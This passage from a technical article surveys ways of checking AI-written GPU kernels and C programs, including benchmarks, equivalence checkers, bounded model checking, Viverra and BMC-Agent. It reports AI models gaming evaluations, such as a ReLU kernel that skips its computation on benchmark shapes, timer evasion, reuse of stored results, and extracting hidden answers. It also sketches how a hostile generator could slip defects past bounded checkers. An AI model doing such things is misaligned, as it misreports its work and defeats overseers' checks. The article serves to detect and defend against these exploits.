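| Row 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 1.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Row 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.2 | 1.8, 1.2 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The benchmark's grid has 32,768 rows and columns, and its predictions are random numbers from 0 to 1, unrelated to the targets. With more than a billion entries, both averages are very close to 1. The typical difference between them is about 0.41/32,768, or 0.0000125, while a tolerance of 10⁻³ allows a difference of 0.002. The kernel passed with an 8.3-fold speed-up.

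In real use, predictions are supposed to depend on the targets. If every prediction equalled its target, the correct loss would be 0 and this kernel would return about 1.

### A skipped step that the inputs hide

*ReLU* replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. For the ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged whenever the tensor has the exact shape used in the benchmark, so an input of −0.5 gives −0.5 instead of 0. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the program would have passed any number of random tests from that range. Because it skipped the computation, Zhang and colleagues measured a 374-fold speed-up, the highest in their study.

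For any other shape, the program ran a real ReLU kernel. Zhang and colleagues think the shortcut was deliberate, which is plausible because KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced a system that searches for fast kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and then optimize the results. The system keeps the optimized kernels and combines them into new ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

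Outside users soon found they could not reproduce the results. One of them measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a reposted press report. The evaluation code had a memory-handling flaw that let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw within days, according to an update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company said the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In the rest of the statement, which the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company apologized, said it had strengthened the evaluation code, and promised to revise its paper.

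Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows that kernels can pass KernelBench's check with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. The AI company Turing reports that the measured speed-up there fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times after contaminated tasks were removed. Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful to other researchers, but *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to filter out suspected exploits before using it for comparison.

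### What a search does to a check

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still fail badly when a search uses it. Suppose a system writes 10,000 kernels for one task:

- 5,000 are correct, and the fastest of them has a speed-up of 2.
- 4,990 have ordinary bugs, and the check catches them all.
- 10 exploit a gap in the check, and they appear to be 50 times as fast as PyTorch.

The check misses only 0.2% of the wrong kernels, but the search keeps the fastest kernel that passes, which is one of the ten. A miss rate measured on ordinary bugs is therefore weak evidence about the kernel that the search returns. The experiment behind KernelBench's five inputs has the same limitation, because it did not examine the kernels with extreme speed-ups separately.

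More searching makes the problem worse. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a gap, the chance that at least one exploit turns up is 1 − 0.999ⁿ after *n* attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

None of this requires a model that intends to cheat. Random variation is enough if the search rewards speed and the exploits are fast.

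Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns a high score, can also make exploits more common from one attempt to the next. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained this way that learned to do its work where the timer did not measure it. It also learned to reuse stored results, which were sometimes close enough to the right answer to pass the tolerance test. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained on KernelBench, reports a memory flaw in the benchmark's code that let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output.

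Exploits have been common enough to affect published scores. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), runtime checks and a review by language models flagged 589 kernels, or 14.5% of an agent's submissions. The most frequent exploit was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. In GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, up to 30% of a model's attempts exploited the evaluation in ways that correctness tests did not catch, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*.

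The same problem now affects estimates of what the strongest models can do. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

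| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method, counting cheating as failure, still depends on detecting the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

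### Better timing, inputs and tolerances

*KernelBench v0.1*, the response from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, adds a calculation of the fastest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so a genuine kernel needs at least about 0.138 milliseconds. This calculation exposes impossibly fast results, but an exploit that shows only a modest speed-up passes.

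The new version also enlarged tasks that had finished in microseconds, where the fixed delay of starting a kernel hid differences in speed, and repaired tasks whose outputs hardly varied. METR had earlier excluded 43 tasks for such reasons, including some with outputs smaller than the tolerance. If the correct output is 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that always returns 0 passes. The developers admit that new exploits appear whenever they fix the known ones, and they recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

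Zhang and colleagues kept the tensor shapes fixed and varied the values. They tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the new ones. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut.

With these tests and a fairer baseline, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so they were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of this drop came from the baseline, in which Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use the GPU's special hardware for matrix multiplication. The new inputs mattered most for single operations.

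Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. They agreed that six were suspicious, and the researchers confirmed four as exploits. One was the hinge-loss kernel, which passed the tests on all four kinds of input because the predictions were still unrelated to the targets. The four fixed changes are also public, so a future model could prepare for them.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) instead recommends testing on shapes that the kernel's author has not seen. Zhang and colleagues object that adapting a kernel to one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. The disagreement is about the precondition, because a kernel has to pass only on the shapes it is advertised for. Either way, varying the shape would not catch the ReLU shortcut, because the program ran a correct kernel for every other shape.

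*The FM Agent* (2025) also tightened the tolerance, from KernelBench's original 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. Zhang and colleagues found 10⁻⁴ too strict for kernels that add numbers in a different order from the reference. When they lowered the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed-up on the tasks it still solved rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the rejected kernels were mostly slow ones that added up long lists.

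But the hinge-loss error of about 0.0000125 would pass even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Harmless rounding can produce differences almost fifty times as large, so no single tolerance can separate errors from rounding on these inputs.

### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

An *equivalence checker* tries to prove that two programs give the same output for every input. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, which they describe as the first such tool for GPU kernels. It works in three steps:

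1. Volta runs both kernels on symbols such as *x*₁ and *x*₂ instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output.
2. While doing so, it checks that no two threads interfere with each other.
3. It tests whether the formulas are equal by the rules of ordinary algebra, without rounding.

Volta accepts a changed order of addition without needing a numerical tolerance, because the formulas (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) are equal. It would also detect the ReLU shortcut whatever inputs a benchmark uses, because max(*x*, 0) and *x* are different formulas.

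Volta proved the correctness of three matrix multiplications written with Claude Code and of a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized to run 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It also rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because their threads could interfere with each other. Those kernels relied on a form of automatic coordination between threads that NVIDIA later dropped.

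When Volta accepts a kernel, the guarantee covers all input values and every order in which the threads might run. But Volta works only if the tensor sizes, memory addresses and branches are known in advance, and it does not support square roots or trigonometric functions. It checks a single *block*, a group of up to about a thousand threads, and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

Proofs that ignore rounding leave another gap. The variance of a list, a measure of its spread, equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For 10,000 and 10,002, this gives 100,020,002 − 100,020,001 = 1, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic both large numbers round to 100,020,000 and the result is 0. GPT-5.5 used this formula in a kernel that passed the standard test but was off by up to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs. A proof that ignores rounding would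 accept the formula, so such proofs do not replace numerical tests.

### Errors that appear only on some runs

In a *race*, two threads access the same memory, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Suppose one thread writes a subtotal and another reads it. If the write almost always happens first, the kernel almost always returns the right answer. A race that causes an error once in 100,000 runs has about a 0.005% chance of showing up in five tests. A company that runs the kernel a million times a day would still get about ten wrong results each day.

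RESOLVE, built by Vedadi Gargary and colleagues, looks for races by recording which memory accesses could conflict, delaying some of them, and checking whether the output changes by even one bit. Exact comparison makes sense because the same kernel runs on the same input, so the order of additions should not change. For 100 kernels written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the median test took 88 seconds.

RESOLVE then compares the kernel with its reference. Language-model agents rewrite both programs in a simpler form with less parallel work, and RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's bit for bit in every test. The agents then try to prove that the simplified programs perform the same calculation, again ignoring rounding. They write the specification from the reference alone, so the kernel under test can't influence it.

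Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found two wrong kernels among KernelBench candidates that had passed the tolerance test. They also found four unreported problems, at least two of them clear bugs, in "mega-kernels" that run an entire AI model at once. All four involved conflicts between blocks, which Volta's check of a single block can't detect. Agents repaired them, and three of the four repairs changed the speed by less than 2%.

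A clean result does not prove that a kernel has no races, because the delays may never produce the execution order that causes the error. RESOLVE also rejects correct kernels whose rounding varies by design, though only one of the 100 kernels used an operation that does this. Only tests check that the simplified version of a kernel matches the original, so a hostile author could hide a branch that no test triggers. If the simplified version left out that branch, the proof would succeed but would not apply to the kernel that actually runs.

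### The four variants

Suppose a benchmark like KernelBench asked for a GPU version of `total` and used the correct version as its reference. The *misread* variant would pass if the random amounts were all positive, for the same reason the ReLU shortcut passes. Reversing the signs of the amounts would reveal the missing limit on refunds if some refunds exceeded that limit.

The *single-value* variant would almost certainly pass five random tests, and even if one of them included the bad cap, the tolerance could hide the extra cent. At 10⁻⁴, an error of one cent passes in any total above about $100. KernelBench's tolerance makes no sense for whole numbers of cents, but a tester who reused its code might not notice.

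Whether the *long-list* variant is caught depends on the shape. With 1,000 amounts it would normally fail at once, but with 64 it gives the right total, so it would pass every test and any correct equivalence check. The *file-writing* variant would also pass because, as with eBPF, the ordinary program around the kernel can write the file, and neither the tolerance test nor Volta would detect it.

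## Bounded model checking of generated C programs

Random tests would almost certainly miss the one cap for which the single-value variant of `total` gives a wrong sum. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, can find this cap without trying the others. Bounded model checking turns a program into such formulas, with each loop limited to *k* passes.

### From a loop to a formula

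Suppose a model writes `total` in C and includes the single-value defect:

```c
int64_t total(const int64_t *amounts, int n, int64_t cap) {
    int64_t result = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        result += clamp(amounts[i], -cap, cap);
    if (cap == 1618033988)
        result += 1;
    return result;
}
```

Here `n` is the number of amounts, and `clamp` limits a value to a range. The checker also needs a condition to test, and it can use the monitor's simple policy that the total of *n* amounts must lie between −*n* × cap and *n* × cap. A programmer can write this as an *assertion*, a statement that a condition must hold at a certain point in the program. A short program called a *harness* then specifies which inputs the checker considers, here any amounts and any permitted cap.

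The checker works in four steps:

1. *Unroll the loop.* It replaces the loop with *k* copies of its body, each inside an `if`. For *k* = 2, this gives:

```c
if (0 < n) {
    result += clamp(amounts[0], -cap, cap);
    if (1 < n) {
        result += clamp(amounts[1], -cap, cap);
        assert(!(2 < n));
    }
}
```

2. *Write equations.* It gives each new value of `result` its own name. For a list with one amount *a* and a cap *c*, the equations are *r*₁ = clamp(*a*, −*c*, *c*), and *r*₂ = *r*₁ + 1 if *c* = 1,618,033,988, otherwise *r*₂ = *r*₁.
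3. *Negate the assertion.* It adds the claim that the assertion fails, which means *r*₂ > *c* or *r*₂ < −*c*.
4. *Solve.* It asks the solver for values that satisfy everything at once.

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, simplified here to *E*ₖ(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*). *E*ₖ(*x*) means that *x* is an execution of the unrolled program, and *P*(*x*) is the assertion. A solution is a *counterexample*, an execution that violates the assertion. If there is no solution, the assertion holds on every execution that satisfies *E*ₖ.

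In the example, `clamp` keeps *r*₁ between −*c* and *c*, so *r*₂ can exceed *c* only if the program adds the extra cent. The cap must therefore be 1,618,033,988. With one amount equal to the cap, the total is 1,618,033,989, one cent too high. The second input adds only one equation for the solver, whereas testing every combination of a cap and an amount would be infeasible.

Solvers are not always this fast. A saboteur could make the extra cent depend on a cryptographic hash of the inputs, which is designed to be hard to reverse. The solver would then probably run out of time, but the result would be "unknown" rather than a pass.

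### When the bound is too small

The last line of the unrolled code, `assert(!(2 < n))`, is an *unwinding assertion*, which checks that the loop has finished after two passes. If the harness allows a list of three amounts, the assertion fails and the checker reports that *k* was too small.

Without unwinding assertions, a clean result can be misleading. DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm*, a course page about the C checker CBMC, explains that when a user turns these assertions off, CBMC assumes that runs beyond the loop bound do not happen, so it ignores any defects in them. With the assertions on, the tester gets a clear warning if the bound is too low. *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, a tutorial for a similar Rust tool called Kani, deliberately sets a bound of 1 for a loop that can run ten times. Kani reports a failed unwinding assertion and lists the other 66 checks as "undetermined".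 With no bound, Kani never finishes checking this loop.

If the unwinding assertion holds, the search has covered every execution that the harness allows. According to Diffblue's *CProver manual*, CBMC can often find a sufficient bound by itself when a loop has a fixed limit. (The number a user gives CBMC counts checks of the loop condition, which *What is loop unwinding?* notes is one more than the number of passes through the body. Here, *k* counts passes.)

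The long-list variant, which ignores everything after the 64th amount, is harder to catch. Leaving out amounts cannot push the total beyond *n* × cap, so the tester needs a stronger assertion, such as one that the total matches a reference implementation's. Even then, the totals can differ only on lists of at least 65 amounts, which take the reference at least 65 loop iterations to add up.

At *k* = 5, the outcome depends on the harness. If the harness allows lists of any length, the unwinding assertion fails, so the tester learns that the bound is too small but not that the function is wrong. If it limits lists to five amounts, every check passes, and the variant is correct for such lists.

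The table shows the results when the harness limits lists to *k* amounts, the solver finishes, and the reference handles refunds correctly:

| Variant | Total within ± *n* × cap, *k* = 5 | Total equals the reference, *k* = 5 | Total equals the reference, *k* = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value | Found | Found | Found |
| Long-list | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Misread | Found | Found | Found |
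| File-writing | Missed | Missed | Missed |

One large refund is enough to expose the misread variant, because it takes the total below the lower limit. The file-writing variant passes because the assertions check only the total.

### Viverra

People who ask a model for code rarely want to write assertions for it. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, have the model write those as well. Their system, Viverra, starts from a plain-language task and takes seven steps:

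1. The model lists properties that the program should have, such as "the output is in ascending order".
2. It writes a C program. The prompt rules out features that are hard to check, such as recursion, and asks for a fixed limit on every loop.
3. It adds the properties to the program as assertions.
4. It makes a reduced copy of the program, with smaller constants, so that no loop runs more than *k* times.
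5. CBMC and another bounded model checker, ESBMC, check each assertion in the reduced copy. Three solver configurations run at the same time for up to 60 seconds each, and Viverra accepts the first definite answer.
6. If an assertion does not pass on its own, Viverra checks it again on the assumption that all earlier assertions hold. If it now passes, it counts as conditionally verified.
7. The model translates the verified assertions into plain-language comments, labelled as facts for the given *k*, and Viverra puts them in the original program.

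The researchers tested Viverra on 17 tasks with GPT-5.1 and *k* = 5. The table shows five of the tasks, and the totals come from adding up all 17:

| Task | Assertions | Verified | Conditionally verified | Unverified | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 22 s |
| Packing a knapsack | 23 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 879 s |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 49 | 43 | 0 | 6 | 2,078 s |
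| Addition in another number base | 23 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 13 s |
| All 17 tasks | 514 | 474 | 5 | 35 | 5,379 s |

The checkers verified 92% of the assertions without conditions. (The paper gives an average of 1.3 unverified assertions per task, but its figures for the individual tasks average 2.1.) The assertions that took longest to check related many parts of the data to each other. In Sudoku, for example, the solvers ran out of time on the assertion that the whole board obeys the rules, which involves every row, column and subgrid.

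A conditionally verified assertion covers only executions where its conditions hold. Viverra lists these conditions, but they can include an earlier assertion that the checkers have refuted.

### False alarms and missing warnings

The 14 failures in the addition task were false alarms. Wu and colleagues found no bugs in the program's logic. The checker modeled certain operators too loosely, so it produced counterexamples that could not happen in the real program.

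*Decalage* (2026), which examines code written by small language models, describes a similar problem in C++. In one setting, ESBMC reported 123 violations but located 96 of them in its own simplified models of the C++ library, not in the generated code. The researchers did not count those 96 as defects, but they did not inspect them individually.

A bounded model checker also finds different problems than tests do. *The Illusion of Safety* compares ESBMC with sanitizers, which detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs. Both methods flagged only 7% of the C++ programs that at least one of them flagged. Sanitizers can detect an error only on a path that a test takes, while ESBMC covers all inputs but only up to its loop bound.

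Viverra adds only verified facts to the program, so the developer does not see false alarms, but this also hides real defects. If the model had written the single-value variant, CBMC could find the bad cap, but the developer would still receive the defective program, with one comment fewer than a correct version and no mention of the cap.

### Whether the comments help readers

The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about generated programs and gave them to online workers with some technical background. For each question, one group saw the program with Viverra's comments and another saw it without. At least 20 people answered each version, for a total of 400 answers.

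The group with comments did better on eight questions and equally well on the other two, and it usually answered faster. When asked in what order a program prints the members of a group of connected points, everyone with the comments answered correctly, compared with 40% of those without.

However, each question was based on a verified assertion, so the comments contained the information needed to answer it. The study shows that people can find and use this information, but not that the comments help them notice bugs. Wu and colleagues also warn that verified comments may lead users to think the whole program is correct.

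### A guarantee about a smaller program

Viverra's guarantee applies to the reduced copy from step 4, but the developer receives the original. In the bubble sort task, for example, the original program has to sort between 1 and 100 numbers, but the model has to lower the maximum to about five in the copy to keep every loop within five passes.

Bounded model checking verified that the reduced program's output is in order for every list of up to five numbers. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ lists of five 32-bit integers, far more than anyone could test. But the result does not cover the other 95 permitted lengths, from 6 to 100 numbers.

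Lowering a constant can also remove a defect. Suppose the original program accepts 100 numbers but stores them in an array with room for only 64. The 65th number would overwrite other data. The reduced copy accepts only five numbers, which fit in the array, so the checker reports no error.

In a game, the reduction can remove most of what the program is supposed to do. The tic-tac-toe task specifies a main loop with a limit such as 1,000 turns. If the copy stops after five turns, the second player cannot win, which takes at least six turns, and the game cannot end in a draw, which takes nine. All 85 assertions passed, but the checkers could not have tested any assertion about draws on a drawn game. Nobody can win Connect Four, another of the 17 tasks, in five turns, because a player needs four pieces in a row and can place at most three.

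Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can hold for the reduced program and fail for the original, and they describe the comments as bounded evidence rather than guarantees about the delivered program.

The reduction also depends on the model. Viverra checks that the reduced copy compiles, but the paper describes no check that only the loop limits have changed. The model might change something else by mistake or, if it is hostile, could leave its defect out of the copy.

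### Assertions that prove too little

A verified assertion is only useful if it could have failed. Viverra's paper shows two of the assertions for bubble sort. One requires the output to be in ascending order. The other compares a swap count with the variable it was copied from one line earlier, so it can never fail. A program that replaced every number with 0 would satisfy both.

If a model fails to account for refunds in `total`, it may do the same in the assertions and require only that the total is at most *n* × cap. The misread variant satisfies this assertion for every list and every cap.

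People make mistakes in specifications too. Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 checks for CBMC and Kani in 24 open-source projects. Only about 5% of the checks showed signs of AI assistance. They found specification errors in 35 harnesses, 34 of which still passed.

One error was in s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections. The harness was supposed to confirm that the program had combined two bytes correctly:

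```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the condition is true whenever `hi` is not zero, whatever the result was. Parentheses around the left-hand side would fix it.

In another harness, a condition meant to pick out special cases was true for every input, so a check of the ordinary cases covered no inputs. It passed because a formula that describes no executions has no solution, whatever the assertion is. Such a result is called *vacuous*. A tester can detect it by adding an assertion that is always false, which should fail if any execution reaches it.

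### BMC-Agent

An operating system has hundreds of functions, and the formula for the whole system would be too large to solve. A tester could check the functions separately, but often nobody has written down what each one requires from the others. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which language-model agents supply these requirements and a bounded model checker tests them.

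For each function, an agent proposes a *contract* with a precondition, which the function's callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns if the precondition was met. The agent reads both the function and the code that calls it, because a contract based only on the function's own code might treat a bug as intended behaviour. When the function being checked calls other functions, the checker replaces many of them with *stubs*, which may return any value that the replaced functions' contracts allow.

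The paper's main example is `read_u32`, a function that reads four bytes from an address without checking that they exist:

1. An agent proposes the precondition that the address is not null.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available, so the function reads past the end.
3. BMC-Agent examines the callers. They all make sure that four bytes are available, so this counterexample can't occur in the current program.
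4. The agent changes the precondition to "at least four readable bytes".
5. CBMC confirms that the function is safe under the new precondition. Each caller now has to satisfy it.

The fourth step is risky because a stricter precondition can remove any counterexample, including one that reveals a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that no known caller violates the new precondition.

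Before reporting a bug, BMC-Agent examines the counterexample in four stages:

1. It replaces the stubs with the real functions and checks whether the failure remains.
2. It works backwards through the callers to see whether they could supply the inputs.
3. An agent writes a program that follows the same chain of calls, and BMC-Agent runs it to see whether the failure occurs.
4. A final audit, partly by a language model, judges whether the situation could arise on the deployed system. This excludes impossible hardware states, for example.

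### Bugs in a generated operating system and compiler

VibeOS is an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C, written with a lot of help from language models. BMC-Agent examined 600 of its functions and collected 3,670 counterexamples, many of them duplicates. It reported 43 possible bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the code.

They also tried FM-Agent, an earlier system in which a language model, instead of a solver, reasons about the contracts:

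| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 120 | 43 |
| Confirmed | 20 | 21 |
| Functions with a confirmed bug | 20 | 13 |
| *Confirmed bugs by type* | | |
| Integer errors, such as overflow | 11 | 13 |
| Accesses outside memory limits and bad pointers | 2 | 7 |
| Broken promises and wrong order of operations | 6 | 0 |
| Errors in handling network packets | 1 | 1 |

BMC-Agent raised far fewer false alarms, but it found none of the bugs in which a function doesn't behave as documented. In one of these, a function in the sound driver reports success after failing to play part of a recording. The function might access only permitted memory, in which case a standard safety check would not report the bug. The two systems found bugs in only four of the same functions.

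The other codebase written largely by language models was Claude's C Compiler, which has about 50,000 lines of Rust. BMC-Agent, using Kani as the checker, found seven defects in it, which the researchers confirmed by reviewing the counterexamples and the source code.

The researchers themselves decided which of these reports were real, so the Linux maintainers' response is useful independent evidence. The researchers submitted 42 fixes based on BMC-Agent's findings, and the maintainers had accepted 14 by late November 2026.

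On 47 VibeOS functions with 11 confirmed bugs, BMC-Agent found only one of the bugs without its final audit, which filters counterexamples. Removing this filter reduced the findings because the agents also use the audit to decide which contracts to repair. BMC-Agent found two of the bugs when it used fixed settings instead of settings that an agent chose for each function.

### What "verified clean" depends on

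If the checker finds no counterexample, BMC-Agent labels the function "verified clean". This means that the function passed the selected checks, within the selected bounds, for inputs that satisfy the inferred precondition. Agents influence each of these choices:

| Choice | What a poor choice could hide |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Failures on inputs that the current callers never supply |
| Postcondition | Wrong results that the postcondition permits |
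| Optional checks, such as integer overflow | Errors of a type that the agent did not select |
| Loop bound | Failures in later passes |
| Stubs | Failures caused by effects that a stub leaves out |

`read_u32` shows the effect of the precondition. The checker reports no errors in it because every caller inside the program supplies four bytes, but another program could call it with only two and cause an out-of-bounds read. Whether that is a bug in `read_u32` or in the other program depends on the contract for `read_u32`.

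The long-list variant could become "clean" in the same way. If every current caller passes at most 50 amounts, an agent might infer a precondition of *n* ≤ 50. The variant would then match the reference on every permitted list, even at *k* = 65. That result would be correct for the current program but would no longer apply once someone added a caller with longer lists.

BMC-Agent records a result as inconclusive if the checker succeeds without having checked any conditions, which gives some protection against empty results. It also records timeouts as inconclusive.

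### Are small examples enough?

Testers who use a low bound rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, the idea that most defects cause a failure on at least one small input. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives the intuition that a five-line routine for deleting an item from a list is unlikely to work for every list of up to 1,007 items and then fail at 1,008.

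For some routines, checking small inputs can be enough to rule out failures at every size. If a program does essentially the same thing on a slightly smaller version of its input, it may be possible to show that every failing input can be reduced to a smaller failing one. The paper uses this argument for certain routines that move through a data structure, but it gives no simple rule for recognizing such programs from their syntax.

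Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, provide some of the best evidence on real defects. They reintroduced 89 known memory defects into four operating systems for small devices. The people who wrote the CBMC harnesses knew which functions to check but not what the defects were. They initially set every loop bound to 1 and raised it only as far as needed to reach all the code.

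| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found with these low bounds | 66 |
| Found after raising a bound | 5 |
| Found after including more source files | 3 |
| Missed because the checker ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

Of the 71 defects in the first two rows, 93% did not need a higher bound. The team had to set a bound for 92 loops; 63% of these needed a bound of only 2 or 3, and the highest was 65.

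All five exceptions involved fixed-size buffers, and most were string copies that overflow only when the text is long enough. The hypothesis is therefore weakest when a program contains a constant that separates short inputs from long ones, as the long-list variant does with 64.

The study probably makes the hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is. The defects came from a public database, and people are less likely to discover and report a defect that appears only on very large inputs. The study also covered only memory errors, not wrong results. In everyday use, bounds are often very low. Kolyakov and colleagues found that half of the checks they studied with explicit bounds had a highest bound of 2 or less, but they could not tell whether such bounds are sufficient or whether developers choose them to save time.

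A hostile generator need not follow the hypothesis. With access to the checker's bound, say *k* = 5, it can write a function that fails only from the sixth item onwards. Keeping the bound secret helps little, because the generator can use a very large threshold. Raising the threshold from 64 to 64,000 adds only three digits to the program, but the checker then has to make a thousand times as many copies of the loop body. With two nested loops, the number of copies of the inner body grows with the square of *k*, from 25 at *k* = 5 to 10,000 at *k* = 100.

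Whatever code the generator produces, the tester can still detect that the bound is too small by keeping the unwinding assertions on and letting the harness supply inputs of every permitted length. A low limit on input length then helps the tester. If bubble sort accepts at most 100 numbers, a saboteur gains nothing from a defect that appears only in longer lists. Checking the delivered program up to that limit would cover every permitted list, provided that the solver finished. If a program has no such limit, ruling out a length-based defect requires a proof that covers any number of loop iterations.

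## Full proofs and what they leave out

A full proof covers every permitted input and any number of passes through a loop. A bounded checker copies the loop body *k* times, whereas a proof considers one pass in general. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that no pass can make false. By mathematical induction, the invariant remains true after any number of passes.

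### A proof of the example function

Let *c* be the cap and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ the amounts. The specification first has to say what limiting an amount means:

*L*(*a*) = *c* if *a* > *c*, −*c* if *a* < −*c*, and *a* otherwise.

It then requires that for every list and every *c* ≥ 0, the function returns *L*(*a*₁) + … + *L*(*a*ₙ). Let *S*(*i*) be the sum of the first *i* terms, with *S*(0) = 0. The invariant is that after *i* passes, `result` equals *S*(*i*).

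1. *Start.* Before the first pass, `result` is 0, which is *S*(0).
2. *One pass.* Suppose `result` is *S*(*i*). The next pass adds max(−*c*, min(*a*, *c*)), where *a* is the next amount. If *a* > *c*, the inner part gives *c*, and the outer part keeps it because *c* ≥ −*c*. If *a* < −*c*, the expression gives −*c*. Otherwise it gives *a*. In each case the pass adds *L*(*a*), so `result` becomes *S*(*i* + 1).
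3. *End.* The loop stops after *n* passes, so the function returns *S*(*n*), as the specification requires.

The loop must also finish. It does, because the number of remaining amounts falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant beside the code. The definitions of `S`, `Max` and `Min` are left out here:

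```dafny
method Total(amounts: seq<int>, cap: int) returns (result: int)
  requires cap >= 0
  ensures result == S(amounts, cap, |amounts|)
{
  result := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |amounts|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |amounts|
    invariant result == S(amounts, cap, i)
  {
    result := result + Max(-cap, Min(amounts[i], cap));
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Dafny turns each step of the argument into a formula and passes it to a solver.

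The loop of the *single-value* variant satisfies the same invariant, so the proof fails only after the loop. In the branch for the bad cap, the function returns *S*(*n*) + 1, but the postcondition requires *S*(*n*).

The loop in the *long-list* variant stops after at most 64 passes. For lists of more than 64 payments, the proof would need *S*(64) = *S*(*n*), which is false for 65 payments of one cent. Raising the threshold from 64 to 64,000 would not help a saboteur here, because the verifier never unrolls the loop.

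A proof can fail even when the program is correct. For example, `result` always lies between −*i* × *c* and *i* × *c* after *i* passes through the loop, but this invariant is too weak to prove what the total is. A person or a model has to find a strong enough invariant.

The outcome also depends on the specification:

| Version | Total within ± *n* × cap | Total limits payments and refunds | Total limits payments only |
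|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Provable | Provable | Not provable |
| File-writing | Provable | Provable | Not provable |
| Single-value | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable |
| Long-list | Provable | Not provable | Not provable |
| Misread | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |

The correct version and the long-list variant both satisfy the first specification for lists of any length, so that specification cannot exclude the variant. The last specification contains the same misreading as the misread variant, so that variant has a complete proof and the correct version has none. None of the three specifications mentions files, so the file-writing variant gets the same results as the correct version.

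### How often models deliver proofs

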